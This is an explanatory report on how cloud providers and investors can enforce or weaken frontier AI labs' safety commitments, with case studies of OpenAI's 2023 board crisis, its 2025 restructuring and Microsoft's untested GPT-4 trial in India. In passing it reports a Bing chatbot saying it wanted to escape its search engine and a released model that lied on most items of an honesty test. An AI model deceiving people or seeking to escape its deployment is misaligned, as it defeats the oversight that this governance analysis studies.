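# Compute Providers and Major Investors as Enforcers or Underminers of AI Labs' Safety Commitments

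## What suppliers and investors can do about a lab's safety commitments

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many have publicly promised to test models for dangerous abilities before release, to refuse certain uses, and in some cases to stop development if the risks grow too large. Few outsiders have any power to enforce these safety promises. But most labs depend on a handful of other companies for money and computing power, and those companies could in principle enforce a lab's promises or make them too expensive to keep.

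The companies that matter most are compute providers and strategic investors. A compute provider supplies or rents out the chips and data centers used to train and run models ("compute" means computing power). A strategic investor is a shareholder that also has a business relationship with the lab, usually as its supplier, customer or rival. Amazon and Google play both roles for Anthropic, and Microsoft does for OpenAI. Below, "financier" means anyone who supplies a lab with money or compute.

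### What a frontier lab buys, and from whom

Training a model and running it for customers both take large numbers of specialized chips working in parallel. Nvidia and AMD sell these chips. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also design their own, which other companies can use only by renting them through those three firms' clouds, according to *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study by the US Federal Trade Commission. The chips need data centers, fast networks, cooling and a lot of electricity. Few companies can spend on the scale of Microsoft, whose capital spending reached $19 billion in a single quarter of 2024, nearly all of it on cloud and AI.

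Changing suppliers is slow. CUDA, the software platform many developers use to program Nvidia's chips, doesn't work with other companies' chips. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and FTC staff found signs in OpenAI's public code that the move was still under way 17 months later.

Herrera and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion in promised cloud purchases in Anthropic's filing for a public share sale in October 2026. At least $389.9 billion of that will go to Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, SpaceXAI and Microsoft. Anthropic owes much of the total under minimum-spend contracts, which require it to pay a set sum whether or not it uses the capacity. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that most of the company's $8.9 billion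 compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. A lab that lost capacity could therefore keep its customers for a while by cutting research, but its next model would be later or weaker. Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centers, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, which would make it less dependent on cloud providers but not on chipmakers.

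### What a safety commitment binds

A safety commitment is a lab's public promise about its own conduct. Many labs publish theirs in a frontier safety policy, which sets out the dangerous abilities the lab tests for (such as helping to make biological weapons) and what it will do if it finds them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a group that evaluates AI models, found twelve companies with such a policy. Nine had set conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development. All twelve had also said they would revise their policies over time, which leaves them free to drop a promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its promise to pause.

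A promise on a website ordinarily gives nobody a contractual right to have it kept. California's SB 53 adds some legal force by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. But the developer still writes the framework, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, as Gallagher points out in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Some lawmakers would also place duties on chip sellers and cloud providers.

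Suppliers and investors who are willing to enforce a safety commitment still have to establish that the lab broke it. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a group that tracks such breaches, describes a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI had rated the model "High" for cybersecurity risk, and critics said that under its policy this rating required safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously over long periods. No independent body existed to settle the dispute. Numerical limits leave less room for argument, but labs can still dispute whether they apply. xAI's policy barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week after publishing the policy, xAI released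 a coding model that scored 71.9 percent and said that the limit did not apply to coding models.

### The levers

A financier that wants to influence a lab's conduct has eight main means of doing so. The examples here are invented.

| Lever | Example | What the financier must be able to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and board seats: power to elect directors or to sit among them | An investor's director votes against releasing an untested model | The proposal and the test results, before the board decides |
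| Consultation rights: a right to hear of decisions and comment, without a vote | A lab tells its cloud partner of a release a month ahead, and the partner objects | The plan, while the lab can still change it |
| Covenant: a promise in a loan or investment contract whose breach gives the other side a stated remedy | A lender may demand early repayment if the lab skips outside testing | The breach, with proof that would stand up in court |
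| Milestone financing: money promised in advance and paid only when the company reaches agreed targets | An investor pays the second half once auditors approve the lab's security | Whether the lab has met the target |
| Termination right: a contractual power to end an agreement, for a stated cause or on notice | A provider stops renting chips to a lab that has broken a listed rule | The cause; if notice alone is enough, nothing |
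| Terms of use: a supplier's rules on what customers may do with its service | A cloud provider bans mass surveillance on its servers | What the customer is running |
| Public or private pressure | A large shareholder complains to the chief executive, or to a newspaper | Enough to make the complaint believable |
| Refusing the next round | An investor buys no new shares after a lab drops a promise | The lab's record up to that point |

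Under milestone funding, the lab must show that it has earned the money, whereas a covenant requires the financier to prove a breach and to want to act on it. A party that is owed a duty can always waive it, meaning choose not to enforce it, and a lab that has received several waivers will reasonably expect another.

Owning shares in a lab does not guarantee a vote. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of nonvoting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners." Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a US company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board. After the share sale, a company owned by the seven founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. An arrangement like this prevents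 a supplier from voting either to reject a safety rule or to keep one.

Termination on notice is the bluntest contractual tool because it requires no reason. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that either side can end Anthropic's agreements for SpaceX capacity on 90 days' notice. Refusing to invest in a lab's next funding round puts pressure on the lab only if it needs money soon. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) estimates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion of it when it filed. A single investor's refusal would therefore have taken a long time to hurt the company.

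### What rights the cloud companies hold

The fullest public account of the contracts is the FTC staff study, which covers three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. The FTC can legally compel companies to produce documents, so its staff saw terms that the companies had never published. The agency released the study on January 17, 2025. Commissioner Ferguson, joined by a second commissioner, dissented in part (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*).

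By then Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion, Amazon $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion, according to press reports and company statements collected by FTC staff. In return, the providers received a share of revenue and either equity or a share of profits, and the labs committed to spending much of the money on the investor's cloud. The providers' influence over the labs' decisions was looser. At least one partnership entitled the provider's executives to advise the lab, and at least one gave the provider advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer's seat on OpenAI's board until it gave the seat up in 2024. According to the FTC staff, the providers had used such rights to varying degrees.

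The firmest terms they describe protect sales. In at least one partnership, the lab could not release a new model on its own service before releasing it on its partner's cloud.

The providers could also learn a good deal about their partners. One received weekly revenue figures and customer updates. Providers had access to model specifications and development methods, and in at least one partnership employees of one company worked inside the other's teams. An engineer in that position might well notice that a lab had skipped a test. But the staff describe no duty for labs to share safety results and no right for providers to enforce a safety promise. The closest thing is OpenAI's statement, when Microsoft gave up its observer's seat, that regular stakeholder meetings would bring "stronger collaboration across safety and security".

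This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the staff were studying competition rather than looking for safety terms. The companies' submissions stop in September 2024, and the staff redacted or anonymized many details, so a safety covenant could be in a passage the public cannot read. Still, a reader of the published version would not conclude that the cloud companies had bargained hard for one.

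### When a threat to enforce is credible

A right has little effect if the lab expects its holder never to use it. The threat is credible when carrying it out would serve the financier's own interests once the lab has broken its promise. As a simple test, a financier enforces only if

p × H + R > L

H is the harm the financier would bear if the broken promise led to a disaster, including damages, lost customers, stricter regulation and a fall in its share value. It excludes harm to everyone else. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, reported that Anthropic warns investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But a company cannot lose more than it has, so H is far less than the total damage in the cases that matter most.

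The chance that enforcing a commitment prevents the harm is p. More exactly, p is the probability of disaster if the breach continues minus the probability if the supplier or investor acts. It is lower when a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, or when the lab can rent compute from another supplier, so a lab with four large suppliers has lowered p for each of them.

R is how much enforcing protects the financier's reputation with regulators, its own staff and the public. R can be negative, since customers may avoid a cloud provider known for cutting customers off.

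L is the revenue and share value that the financier would lose by enforcing. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic pays only as the capacity is delivered, so a provider that withheld its machines would lose that income unless it could rent them to someone else. One provider in the FTC study noted internally that if its partner defaulted, it could resell the capacity or use it in-house. L may therefore be a small fraction of the contract when chips are scarce and nearly all of it when there is a glut.

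Shares in the lab appear on both sides of the test. Suppose the financier owns a fraction s of a lab. A disaster would reduce the lab's value by W, and enforcement, perhaps by delaying a release, would reduce it by D. The stake then adds s × p × W to the case for enforcing and s × D to the case against, a net effect of

s × (p × W − D)

In a hypothetical case, a provider owns 10 percent of a lab worth $500 billion. A disaster would destroy $400 billion of that value, and enforcing the lab's safety commitments would cost the lab $25 billion. If enforcement lowers the chance of disaster by 5 percentage points, it saves the lab an expected $20 billion, which is $5 billion less than it costs, so the provider's stake gives it a $0.5 billion incentive not to enforce. At 10 points, the expected saving is $40 billion, and the stake gives the provider a $1.5 billion incentive to enforce. The break-even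 point is 6.25 points. A bigger stake increases the incentive in either case but doesn't change its direction.

The provider also has interests apart from its shares. Suppose a disaster would cost it $60 billion in other ways, which is an expected $3 billion with p back at 5 points, and its reputation is worth $1 billion. Subtracting the $0.5 billion leaves $3.5 billion, so the provider will enforce if it would lose less revenue than that. It would enforce if other customers were waiting for the machines, when it might lose $2 billion, but not if the machines would stand idle, when it might lose $8 billion.

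All three providers in the FTC study also develop their own AI models, so slowing a partner down could win them business. That reduces what they stand to lose financially by enforcing a safety commitment, but it also gives the lab, and any judge, a reason to doubt that safety was the motive.

### The prediction that funders will not tolerate costly promises

In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted, in a passage that Gallagher quotes, that frontier safety policies can and will "easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". In their view, labs' dependence on their funders is enough to undermine safety commitments. Only a few investors and compute providers can cover the cost of staying at the frontier, and they want a return and can choose where to put their money. A lab that might withhold a finished model for reasons of conscience is a worse investment than one that would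 sell it, so, they argue, the cautious lab must either do the same or lose its compute.

The prediction applies only to safety measures that cost more than they earn, especially a long halt in development. Many other safety measures raise returns, because customers pay for models that are reliable and hard to misuse.

A threat to punish a lab for too much caution also has to pass the test above. A provider that cut off a lab for delaying a release would lose the lab's payments and reduce the value of its own shares. Funders that have already invested billions in a lab are therefore more likely to express impatience through the terms of the next investment than to abandon their existing stake.

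The harder problem is telling from outside why a lab dropped a costly promise. It may have expected its investors to object, even if none of them had said anything. It may also have been responding to competitors, the reason Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, gave for abandoning unilateral commitments. Hermle and Leicht's argument would have better support if a funder demanded a weaker promise, or withdrew after a lab kept a costly one. The argument would be weaker if a funder kept funding a lab while the lab's refusal cost it money.

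## OpenAI's investors and its nonprofit board, 2023 to 2025

On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later it agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him resigned. The board had full legal control of OpenAI and the investors had almost no formal say, so those who wanted the decision reversed had to act without formal authority. In 2025 OpenAI changed its corporate form to suit its investors, and two state attorneys general set conditions on the change.

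### A nonprofit in control

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. By 2017 its founders had concluded that they needed a far larger computer. "If there is no funding, there is no big computer," Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and later chief scientist, told a court in 2026, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. In 2019 the nonprofit set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise the money. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and had put in $13 billion by January 2023.

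The UK's Competition and Markets Authority later examined the contracts, and its *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) sets out their main terms. Each investor could earn up to a fixed multiple of its investment, and anything above that went to the nonprofit. If the cap were ten times, for example, a $1 billion investment that grew to $50 billion would pay the investor $10 billion and the nonprofit $40 billion. Investors had only the kinds of voting rights that normally protect a financial investor. The nonprofit wholly owned the company that managed the subsidiary, so the nonprofit's board had the final say on strategy and on who ran OpenAI.

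Microsoft's 2019 and 2021 agreements had allowed it to appoint a director to the nonprofit's board, but it never did, and the 2023 agreements left out that right. But Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and held a license to most of OpenAI's technology, excluding AGI.

Most of OpenAI's venture capital investors had bought in through a $300 million purchase of existing shares in April 2023 that valued the company at $29 billion. Mathews (2023) reported in *OpenAI's venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table* that the purchase gave them a share of future profits but no control. OpenAI stated on its website that the nonprofit existed to benefit "humanity, not OpenAI investors."

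### Five days in November 2023

The nonprofit's board had six members at the start of November 2023. Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, worked for the company, and Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo were outside directors. On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outside directors voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman, and they also removed Brockman from the board. They gave Microsoft less than an hour's notice. They said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid." Brockman resigned from the company within hours, and three senior researchers followed.

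Many employees had money at stake. The Information reported that Thrive Capital, a venture firm, was leading a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, about three times its April valuation. The buyers planned to spend up to $1 billion, possibly more, and expected to close the deal in December. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell said they expected the sale to collapse or the price to fall. That night, as staff worked to bring Altman back, the sale appeared safe again.

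Investors spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return (Mollman, 2023, *OpenAI investors are pushing for Sam Altman’s return*). The board instead hired a new interim chief executive on Sunday, its second in three days. Just before midnight, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new AI lab inside Microsoft.

On Monday nearly all of OpenAI's more than 700 employees signed a letter to the board, threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. The same day, venture investors told reporters they were considering a lawsuit, and Nadella publicly called for changes to OpenAI's governance. *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing* (Jones, 2023) quoted him as saying that "surprises are bad."

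On Tuesday morning Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, publicly confirmed that Microsoft would hire any OpenAI employee who wanted to join. Late that evening OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive, though not yet as a director. Toner and McCauley would leave the board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, would join D'Angelo, the only director to stay. The Information reported that the share sale was back on track. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024.

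### What moved the directors

Much of the inside evidence comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, another co-founder, who accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of betraying the nonprofit's mission and Microsoft of helping them. The trial in spring 2026 produced sworn testimony and internal messages. The advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jurors did not decide whether Musk's claims were right, Fortune (2026) reported.

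The investors' threat to sue was probably the weakest pressure on the board. Paul Weitzel, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, told Tong, Hu and Godoy in *OpenAI investors considering suing the board after CEO's abrupt firing* that the investors would have a "weak case," because the law gives directors wide latitude to make business decisions, including bad ones. The directors owed their duties to the nonprofit, and the subsidiary's legal form may have protected them further. Minor Myers, a law professor at the University of Connecticut, thought employees had more leverage than the venture capitalists.

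Sutskever's account supports Myers. He helped bring about Altman's dismissal and then voted to reverse it. Asked why, he said he had feared that the instability would destroy OpenAI, and he called the reversal "a Hail Mary," according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra (2026). In an earlier deposition, he described a meeting at which OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would not survive without Altman and that its destruction would be contrary to the mission. He recalled Toner replying that letting it be destroyed could be consistent with the mission, but he disagreed. The staff's threat therefore influenced him partly because he thought the mission needed OpenAI to survive.

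The employees' pressure is harder to separate from the investors'. A threat by 700 people to resign is more believable when one employer will hire them all and already has the chips and a license to the technology they work on. Nadella testified that he made the job offers because he feared a mass departure, and that he wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from founding a rival or joining Google or Musk's company, xAI. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said. Whatever his motive, the offers let staff carry out their threat without losing their work.

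The share sale also gave employees a financial reason to want Altman back, whatever they thought of the board's complaints. Nobody has shown how much this mattered. Loyalty to Altman or anger at how the board had acted would also have led people to sign the letter. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had not been worried about losing his own shares.

Microsoft's most effective move was offering jobs to OpenAI's staff, which was not one of the eight levers listed earlier. It did so without casting a vote, claiming a breach of contract or cutting off OpenAI's computers. The board controlled OpenAI as a legal entity, but it couldn't make the staff stay, and most of the company's value depended on them. Nadella made a related point on the stand, saying "We have agency" and that Microsoft's position in the technology would not simply have disappeared if OpenAI had imploded.

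The directors also weakened their position by explaining so little. Nadella said he never received a specific reason beyond the phrase in the public statement, and he called the handling of the dismissal "amateur city." The directors did have a detailed case, set out in a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct that Sutskever had written and sent them by disappearing email because he feared it would leak. Sutskever later said that the process had been rushed and the board was inexperienced. Meanwhile, McCauley testified, the directors were hearing reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup," as Piedmont Exedra reported from an earlier day of the trial. A fuller explanation might have persuaded some of the staff not to sign. It might also have exposed the directors to lawsuits or deepened the split, so it is unclear whether it would have saved the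 decision.

### Whether safety was the reason

Sutskever's memo accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment that was bad for developing AGI safely. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year. Toner told the court that the board removed Altman because of a pattern of behavior related to his honesty and his resistance to oversight, Fortune (2026) reported. McCauley said doubts were growing about whether the nonprofit board had meaningful oversight of the business when the stakes for safety were about to rise.

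One of the complaints about Altman's honesty concerned a safety review. Mira Murati testified that, while she was OpenAI's chief technology officer, Altman wrongly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. She also described him "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another," in testimony reported by Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Sutskever's memo included Murati's account of a disputed safety review. He admitted under questioning that he hadn't checked the account with the lawyer concerned and didn't know whether the model had gone through the review.

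People outside the board understood the dismissal differently. An internal OpenAI memo seen by Reuters attributed the dismissal to a "breakdown of communications." In an email published in Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026), Scott told colleagues at Microsoft that Sutskever had been increasingly at odds with Altman over various issues. Nadella suspected "jealousies." But neither Scott nor Nadella had taken part in the board's discussions, and Microsoft had billions of dollars at stake in Altman's return.

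The directors most likely removed Altman because they had stopped believing what he told them. This worried them partly because they were supposed to oversee the safety of OpenAI's work. They described a pattern of conduct, and did not say they were trying to stop a dangerous model or accuse OpenAI of breaking a published safety commitment. Investors and staff overturned a decision about who should run the lab, so the case only partly supports Hermle and Leicht's prediction that funders will make labs drop costly safety promises. If the directors were right about Altman, though, the reversal also made it harder for any later board to get honest answers about safety.

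### The UK's finding on Microsoft

The Competition and Markets Authority opened an investigation on December 8, 2023, because it suspected that Microsoft had gained control of OpenAI through its part in Altman's return. UK merger law distinguishes material influence, the ability to affect a company's policy, from de facto control, the ability to determine it. Microsoft conceded that it had held material influence since 2019, so the investigation focused on whether it now had control.

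On March 5, 2025, the regulator decided that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy but could not dictate it. It described Microsoft as "an influential actor, rather than a driver" in the November events. Microsoft had hardly spoken to the directors after Altman's dismissal. The regulator thought Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support, but OpenAI's staff and executives had organized the letter. Altman had also consulted Microsoft about the new board, but the regulator judged Microsoft's role there "not decisive."

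In a text thread shown at the 2026 trial, Altman discussed board candidates with Nadella, Scott and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, on November 21, 2023, as he negotiated his return. According to GeekWire, Scott gave "a strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had objected to Greene and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Smith thought Summers was "too risky." Altman asked whether they could accept him anyway, and Summers joined the board.

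The thread broadly fits the regulator's account. Microsoft failed to keep Summers off the board, and Nadella testified that the directors could have ignored all his suggestions. But neither of the candidates he opposed joined the board, and Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom he proposed, joined in March 2024. The messages don't show whether Microsoft's opinion made the difference. Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he suggested had a background in safety, and Nadella replied that he didn't think safety was the problem. He wanted directors mature enough to make sure that OpenAI "doesn't blow up."

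Microsoft's observer seat on the nonprofit's board lasted only from December 2023 to July 2024. The regulator found that Microsoft's control of OpenAI's computing was a more important source of power. Documents from both companies suggested that Microsoft could use compute to put significant pressure on OpenAI. OpenAI at first told the regulator that Microsoft had no material influence over it. By September 2024 it was describing Microsoft's position in five critical inputs, which the published decision does not name. In January 2025 Microsoft agreed to let OpenAI buy more of its compute from other providers, which weakened the case for finding that Microsoft controlled OpenAI.

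The regulator's finding concerns only who decides what OpenAI sells and to whom. The regulator did not examine whether Microsoft had ever pressed OpenAI to test a model more or less thoroughly. OpenAI told the regulator that it alone decided which models to develop and how to divide resources between research, safety work and products.

### Money that depended on a new form

OpenAI's need for compute soon outgrew its arrangement with Microsoft. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion from Thrive, Nvidia, the Japanese investment group SoftBank and others, and Microsoft added to its stake. The investors received convertible interests, which can later become another kind of holding, such as ordinary shares. On December 27 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation with ordinary stock, so it could raise more capital on more conventional terms. A month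 later the press reported that SoftBank was discussing an investment of up to $25 billion.

Some of the money that SoftBank and others promised was milestone financing, which would shrink or lapse unless OpenAI changed its corporate structure. This gave investors a kind of power they had lacked in November 2023, when the venture firms had no votes and a weak legal case. If OpenAI did not restructure, investors with conditional commitments could pay less without needing a vote or a lawsuit. But they could have wanted the new structure for its uncapped returns and tradable shares, without caring how OpenAI tested its models.

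Microsoft also had leverage. OpenAI told the Competition and Markets Authority that Microsoft had an incentive to use its position in the restructuring to gain more influence. The regulator thought the way Microsoft might have used one of its investor protections was consistent with a high degree of influence.

OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business but left it a large shareholding, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI is a Delaware nonprofit, and under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity." Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings had begun a review in October 2024. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who supervises charitable assets in the state where OpenAI operates, was also investigating.

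A group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta in April 2025 to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI replied in May, in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), that the petitioners had "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus and its planned changes. By then the two attorneys general had pressed OpenAI to change its plans. OpenAI agreed to keep the new corporation under the nonprofit's control, and after months of further negotiation both states let the restructuring go ahead at the end of October.

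Microsoft received about 27 percent of the new company and the nonprofit 26 percent, California Insider reported, leaving 47 percent for employees and other investors. The restructuring also removed the cap on Microsoft's returns and gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's technology after AGI. In the invented example above, the nonprofit would have received everything the investment earned beyond the first $10 billion. Now it shares in OpenAI's growth from the first dollar, but only in proportion to its stake. Whether this is better for the nonprofit depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes and on what the caps were.

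### What the attorneys general required

Although the nonprofit owns only 26 percent of the public benefit corporation, it controls the company through a special class of stock, called Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint directors and the power to remove them. The corporation needs the nonprofit's written approval to create any other shares with a vote on directors, to change its stated mission or to sell itself. These terms appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed on October 27.

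The most important safety term concerns the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, which can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems." It can do this even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The power predates 2025. The memorandum describes it as one the committee already had and will keep, and traces the committee's authority to a September 2024 board resolution. The agreement requires the corporation and the nonprofit to put the committee's approval right into a contract, and OpenAI must notify California before making any material change to the committee's authority.

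Another term, set out in the company's charter, requires the corporation's board to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. In an ordinary public benefit corporation, a director who voted to stop a lucrative model would have to justify the cost to investors, but an OpenAI director who did so for safety reasons would not.

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the corporation's. He may attend all the corporation's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. Delaware required that, within a year, at least one other director serve only on the nonprofit's board, and California set the same deadline.

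California's agreement with OpenAI also lets the state attorney general monitor the company. Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year. OpenAI must give the office 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a change of mission or any weakening of its special shares. The attorney general can hire experts to review such a change at the nonprofit's expense. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent.

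A public official can enforce these terms in court, which makes them much firmer than a promise on a website. But they protect the committee's power without requiring the committee to use it. California could sue if OpenAI stripped the committee of its authority. If the committee knowingly approved a release that posed a serious risk, however, the attorney general would have to argue that its members had breached their broader duties to the nonprofit, which would be much harder to prove. The 21-day notice covers only changes in control and structure, so it does not require OpenAI to tell California about a dangerous model before releasing it.

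### Weaker control, or control that a court can enforce

Those who think investors weakened the nonprofit can point to the one time it openly defied them. Its directors used their most basic power and dismissed Altman, and within a week most of them had gone. Their successors know that staff can leave and that Microsoft was ready to hire them. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory," because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The dismissal was arguably an attempt to do so, but its failure strengthens his point.

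The restructuring gives this side more evidence. It gave investors ordinary shares, removed the cap on Microsoft's profits and left Microsoft with a larger stake than the nonprofit. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that other critics thought the deal had serious gaps. Musk's lead lawyer, Marc Toberoff, called it a "hastily arranged deal" in Bloomberg's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025), though he was speaking for a competitor who wanted the restructuring undone.

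Supporters of the settlement compare it with OpenAI's original proposal. Without the attorneys general, the nonprofit would have become a large shareholder with no control. Instead it kept the power to choose directors, and the company's charter now includes the rule that safety comes before profit. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the original plan, said it was pleased with that rule, which it called "a critical foundational requirement". Bonta told Fortune (2025) that the concessions would ensure OpenAI put safety first and used its charitable assets for their intended purpose.

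On this view, the investors' behavior in 2025 also counts against the prediction that funders will not tolerate costly promises. Microsoft accepted shares in a company whose directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety questions. However, the promise was easier to accept because it had not yet cost Microsoft anything. Microsoft may have judged that the committee would seldom stop a release, or that the larger return was worth the risk.

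The evidence supports both sides, because they mostly address different questions. The settlement made it harder for investors to take control away from the nonprofit. It did much less to protect directors from the kind of pressure that worked in 2023, which came from outside the company's legal structure and would have broken none of the settlement's rules. A future board would have some advantages over the old one. Delaying a model is a smaller shock than dismissing a popular chief executive, so fewer employees would have reason to leave. The committee could cite a written power and a duty to disregard shareholders, whereas the directors of 2023 offered one vague phrase. OpenAI also now has several compute suppliers, so it depends less on any one of them.

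Much depends on whether the people who can halt a release are independent enough to do so. When Taylor testified in May 2026, the boards of the nonprofit and the corporation had the same members, except that Kolter sat only on the nonprofit's. Any other member of his committee therefore also sat on the board of the company whose release they might have to halt.

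## Safety terms in Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI

Two arrangements between Microsoft and OpenAI limited what the companies could do with OpenAI's most capable models. A joint committee called the Deployment Safety Board was meant to review those models before release, which gave each company a say over the other's launches. The AGI clause tied Microsoft's rights to whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft bypassed the board at least once, and the companies negotiated away most of the AGI clause between 2023 and 2026.

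### The Deployment Safety Board

In October 2023, Microsoft described the board in a statement for the UK government's AI safety summit (Microsoft, 2023). The two companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and when a model reached one, the board reviewed it before its "first release or downstream deployment." Downstream deployment means building a model into another product, such as Microsoft's Bing search engine. The review included finding out what the model could do. Microsoft wrote that the companies had set up the process in 2021, "well ahead of regulation," and had used it on several frontier models, including GPT-4.

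The joint board went further than the arrangements FTC staff found in cloud partnerships generally, where providers could at most advise a lab or hear of its plans early. It dealt specifically with safety, met before release and covered both companies' products. But its voting rules and any penalty for ignoring it are not public.

The joint committee does seem to have withheld approval at times. In winter 2022 Altman told OpenAI's nonprofit directors that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. The other two may have been awaiting a decision. Either way, the directors relied on Altman to tell them what the committee had decided.

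### The test in India

Microsoft launched a chatbot in Bing in February 2023. It soon became notorious for telling New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and wanted to escape the search engine. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India had apparently encountered the chatbot months earlier. According to Semafor, Microsoft did not at first disclose that it had tested the chatbot there, although its president, Brad Smith, had said the company thoroughly assessed the technology before releasing it.

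The more serious allegation came in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, complained publicly that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in Bing without the joint board's approval. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Microsoft denied this. Microsoft later confirmed the test, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarizes an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz for The New Yorker. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without clearance.

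Hagey also writes that the committee had not approved the test, and a company has little reason to falsely confirm such a thing after denying it. The report that OpenAI objected beforehand is less certain. In June 2023, Lokmat Times carried an agency story, based on Wall Street Journal reporting, that said OpenAI had warned Microsoft to move slowly on the Bing chatbot and Microsoft launched it anyway. The two accounts may describe the same warning.

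### A veto that nobody enforced

Microsoft could run the test because it already had the model. A few of its teams had access to the code and weights of OpenAI's models, according to the same agency story. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with the weights, the software and enough chips can run the model. OpenAI therefore had no technical way to stop the test. The joint board could stop Microsoft only if Microsoft submitted the test for review and then accepted the board's decision.

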